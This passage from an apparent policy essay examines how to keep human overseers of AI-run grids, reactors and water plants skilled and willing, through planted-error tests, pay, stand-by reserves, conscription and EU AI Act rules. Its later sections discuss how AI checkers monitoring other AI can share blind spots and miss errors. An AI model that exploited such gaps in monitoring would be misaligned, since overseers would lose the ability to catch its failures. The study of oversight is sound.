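A careful check changes the result only when the AI is wrong, so at an error rate of 1% it raises the overseer's expected pay by 0.01 × $50, or 50 cents. If the AI made a tenth as many errors, the employer would have to pay ten times as much for the same attention. The bonus provides the same 50-cent incentive (0.05 × $10) however good the AI is, and costs the employer at most 50 cents per case on average.

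The proof assumes that people can't tell planted errors from ordinary cases. In practice, people may learn to recognise planted errors and then catch only those. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's real mistakes, but there may be few of them, and none would resemble a completely new kind of failure. An employer also can't send false readings to an operator who might act on them and disturb a live grid. Planted errors are safer in a simulator, a replay of an earlier shift, or a queue of decisions that have not yet taken effect.

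Gan and Gan suggest combining such tests with the main features of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular test, and a supervised return to duty for anyone who falls short. The minimum would depend on how many errors people must be able to catch, rather than being a fixed number of hours. The same test cases can also reveal that the automated checker has become worse.

This remedy would improve overseers' ability more than any other, but its effect on their willingness is less clear. Some would enjoy the challenge, but others who don't need the job might leave rather than face another exam. Employers could lose fewer overseers if they used poor results to plan training before suspending anyone.

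### High wages and stand-by pay

Higher pay is the obvious way to make more people willing, and a rich country could afford a lot of it. An extra $100,000 a year for each of the roughly 165,000 people who run America's grid, reactors, air traffic and water plants would cost

165,000 × $100,000 = $16.5 billion

or about 0.05% of the country's output. Utilities with tight budgets might still need the state to pay.

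Even at high wages, people with a generous unearned income may turn down night shifts, and high wages help people save enough to retire early. Employers might therefore do better to offer part of a pay rise as shorter shifts or longer holidays, which well-off people can't buy for themselves while they keep a full-time job.

Higher pay can attract more applicants, which lets an employer choose more capable overseers. But it doesn't keep them alert, because they receive a salary whether or not they are attentive. Some of their pay should therefore depend on test results.

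Stand-by pay is a cheaper way to keep former operators available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each desk has two of them, who each receive $10,000 a year and another $40 an hour for 100 hours of exercises:

2 × ($10,000 + 100 × $40) = $28,000

Regular pay for the desk is about $353,000 (4.9 people at $72,000 each), so this reserve would add 8%, plus the cost of simulators and instructors. Only people who passed an unaided test would receive the $10,000, because otherwise the employer might be paying people who couldn't do the job.

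A commitment of 100 hours a year is close to what the median older American volunteer already gives, so it might appeal to people who would never go back to full-time work. But they would get much less practice than regular staff, so they would mainly be useful in long emergencies.

### Status and careers

An employer can also try to make the job more appealing in itself, for example by combining desk shifts with teaching and more varied work. Utilities could give dispatchers more recognition by publishing accounts of failures that their staff prevented. The experience of the volunteer fire departments suggests that fair treatment by colleagues and chiefs matters at least as much.

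In the model by Singh and colleagues, employers compete for workers by offering jobs that build skill, which supports this approach. But those workers value skill partly because it raises their future wages. If people no longer needed wages, practice would have to attract them in other ways, such as by being interesting or bringing them respect.

Beginners need a career path in which AI doesn't do all their thinking. Singh and colleagues mention that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI. A utility could similarly have trainees write down a diagnosis before they see the AI's. It could also pay for their training in return for several years of service, which would help if few people were willing to spend two unpaid years learning the job.

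Experienced staff may have a reason not to share what they know. Catalini and colleagues describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts who turn their knowledge into training data for AI help make themselves unnecessary. An operator asked to do this may reasonably conclude that the job has no future. Employers who want to keep such people could also have them teach trainees and design the planted faults.

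Better careers could improve both willingness and ability, but nobody seems to have tested such a package on control-room staff. It would also take effect slowly, since a profession needs more than a year to build a good reputation.

### Conscripts and jurors

If too few people volunteered, a government could compel people to train as overseers. Switzerland requires most able-bodied men to serve in a militia army. An ordinary soldier typically serves 245 days, made up of 18 weeks of basic training and six later refresher courses of about three weeks each. Men who don't serve usually pay an extra tax of 3% of their income. In November 2025, about 84% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to extend compulsory service to women and broaden it to other kinds of work for the community. Even a country used to conscription may therefore resist new forms of it.

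A 19-day refresher course with 12-hour shifts would provide 228 hours of practice, close to the yearly minimum of 240 for reactor operators. But conscripts would get all their practice at once and then lose skill for 11 months. Initial training is a bigger obstacle because it takes a reactor operator at least 18 months, more than twice as long as a Swiss soldier's entire service.

The numbers would also be enormous. If the 165,000 American posts each require 1,800 hours of work a year and each conscript provides 228, the country would need

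165,000 × 1,800 / 228 ≈ 1.3 million people

and would have to train all of them. Conscription guarantees that people turn up, but it doesn't make them willing. It would probably reduce ability too, by replacing a few experienced people with many beginners. Conscripts would be more useful for simple tasks that they could learn in a few weeks, such as answering one type of question from driverless cars.

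Jury service demands much less of each person. In the mid-2000s, American courts summoned about 32 million people a year, of whom roughly 1.5 million served on a jury, according to the National Center for State Courts. Federal courts pay jurors $50 a day. Jurors can be chosen at random because a trial needs ordinary judgement, and lawyers and witnesses explain everything else. Random selection would not work for grid operators, because most people could not diagnose a voltage problem.

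Randomly chosen citizens might still be able to judge whether a utility had run its skill tests honestly, or whether an AI system should be making a certain kind of decision. Random selection also makes it hard for an attacker to get the job by volunteering, as whoever used the name Jia Tan did at XZ Utils.

A company could instead rotate its own engineers through the control room for a few weeks each year. They would need less training than conscripts because they would already know much of the system, and they would probably resent the duty less if they had agreed to it when they took the job. But anyone who disliked it could resign.

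### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act already requires human oversight of some infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, the Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page mainly concerns design. Companies that make high-risk systems must enable overseers to understand the systems' limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and halt the system in a safe state. Its *Article 26* page requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need.

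These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of uses that includes critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility could therefore install an AI system before December 2027 and run it for years without having to meet either article.

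The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, excluding those that only improve performance or efficiency. An AI that schedules power stations to save money might therefore fall outside the rules, even if the operators gradually forgot how to schedule them without it. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes them as "a narrow gateway" to the high-risk category.

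Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how people should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to check that they can manage without it. Neither article makes people more willing to do the job, and neither requires minimum hours of practice, a test without AI or a set number of staff. Article 14 does require two competent people to confirm certain decisions separately, but only when AI has identified a person from biometric data such as their face.

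This gap could undermine another part of Article 26, which requires an organisation to suspend its AI if it has reason to think the AI presents a serious risk. A water company can do this safely only if its staff can run the plant without the AI, but the Act does not require anyone to keep a reserve of such staff.

Much will depend on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of approaches, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Regulators could use a checklist to confirm that an overseer has a certificate, but not that they can still find an error. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on both articles, and could recommend in those guidelines regular tests with the AI switched off.

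### Do people add anything to capable AI?

All these remedies would waste money if people couldn't improve on the AI. Gaube and colleagues, citing a 2022 paper by Green, write that people may be unable to oversee AI effectively in some situations. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two working alone. Singh and colleagues report that this was especially likely when the AI was better than the person.

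Most of these experiments used older and simpler AI, and their results varied enormously, so we can't infer much about any particular job today from the average. But newer evidence is broadly similar. Singh and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnoses, although the model did well by itself. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people made less effort when the AI seemed confident. The best policy the paper identified was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones. Also showing people the AI's predictions added almost no further benefit.

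A simple calculation shows why checking every decision can do more harm than good. Suppose an AI makes 100,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. An overseer who catches half of all errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound decisions would

catch 0.5 × 100 = 50 errors

and wrongly flag 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995 sound decisions

That is about 100 false alarms for every error caught. If the overseer reversed every decision they flagged, the results would be much worse than with no overseer.

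Now suppose the AI has failed and half of its next 1,000 decisions are wrong. The same overseer would catch 250 errors and raise only 25 false alarms, so their skill would be very valuable. A reserve is meant for such failures, but the experiments mostly measure how much people add while the AI works normally.

The objection is therefore convincing for routine checks of a reliable AI, but weaker for standby. It does mean overseers must know when the AI has failed, so somebody has to keep testing the AI. The policy Agarwal and colleagues recommend also depends on this testing, because an AI that is confidently wrong would never pass its mistakes to a person. If employers conclude that people add little and let them stop practising, people will lose their skills and will then add little.

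### Independent AI checkers and safe shutdown

A second AI could check the one running the infrastructure, which would cost much less than maintaining human overseers' skills. Catalini and colleagues call this a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence, because the two systems may miss the same errors.

Suppose each of two checkers misses 1% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both overlook

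0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one error in 10,000. But if the second checker shares half of the first one's blind spots, both overlook at least one error in 200, which is 50 times as many.

This is a good reason to use checkers from different companies, with different training data and methods, and to test whether they miss the same planted errors. It doesn't count strongly against AI checkers in general, because people share blind spots too. For example, 15 of the 16 airline pilots followed the same false speed readings. Gan and Gan accept that a second checker may leave little or no need for a human reserve if it is informative enough and keeps working when the first one fails. The remaining experts could then focus on testing the checkers, which would take far fewer people than standing by at every desk.

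A system that can stop safely, such as a driverless truck or a reactor, also needs a smaller reserve. Staff still have to deal with the consequences of the stop and restart it, but the employer has more time to call in help.

A regulator could base the required reserve of trained overseers on how long a service can safely manage without the AI. A power grid has no safe way to stop, so its operator would need enough practised people on duty at all times. A water plant may be able to stop for a few hours while its storage tanks last, so a water company with a day's supply in its tanks could rely more on former staff who live nearby and have passed a recent test.
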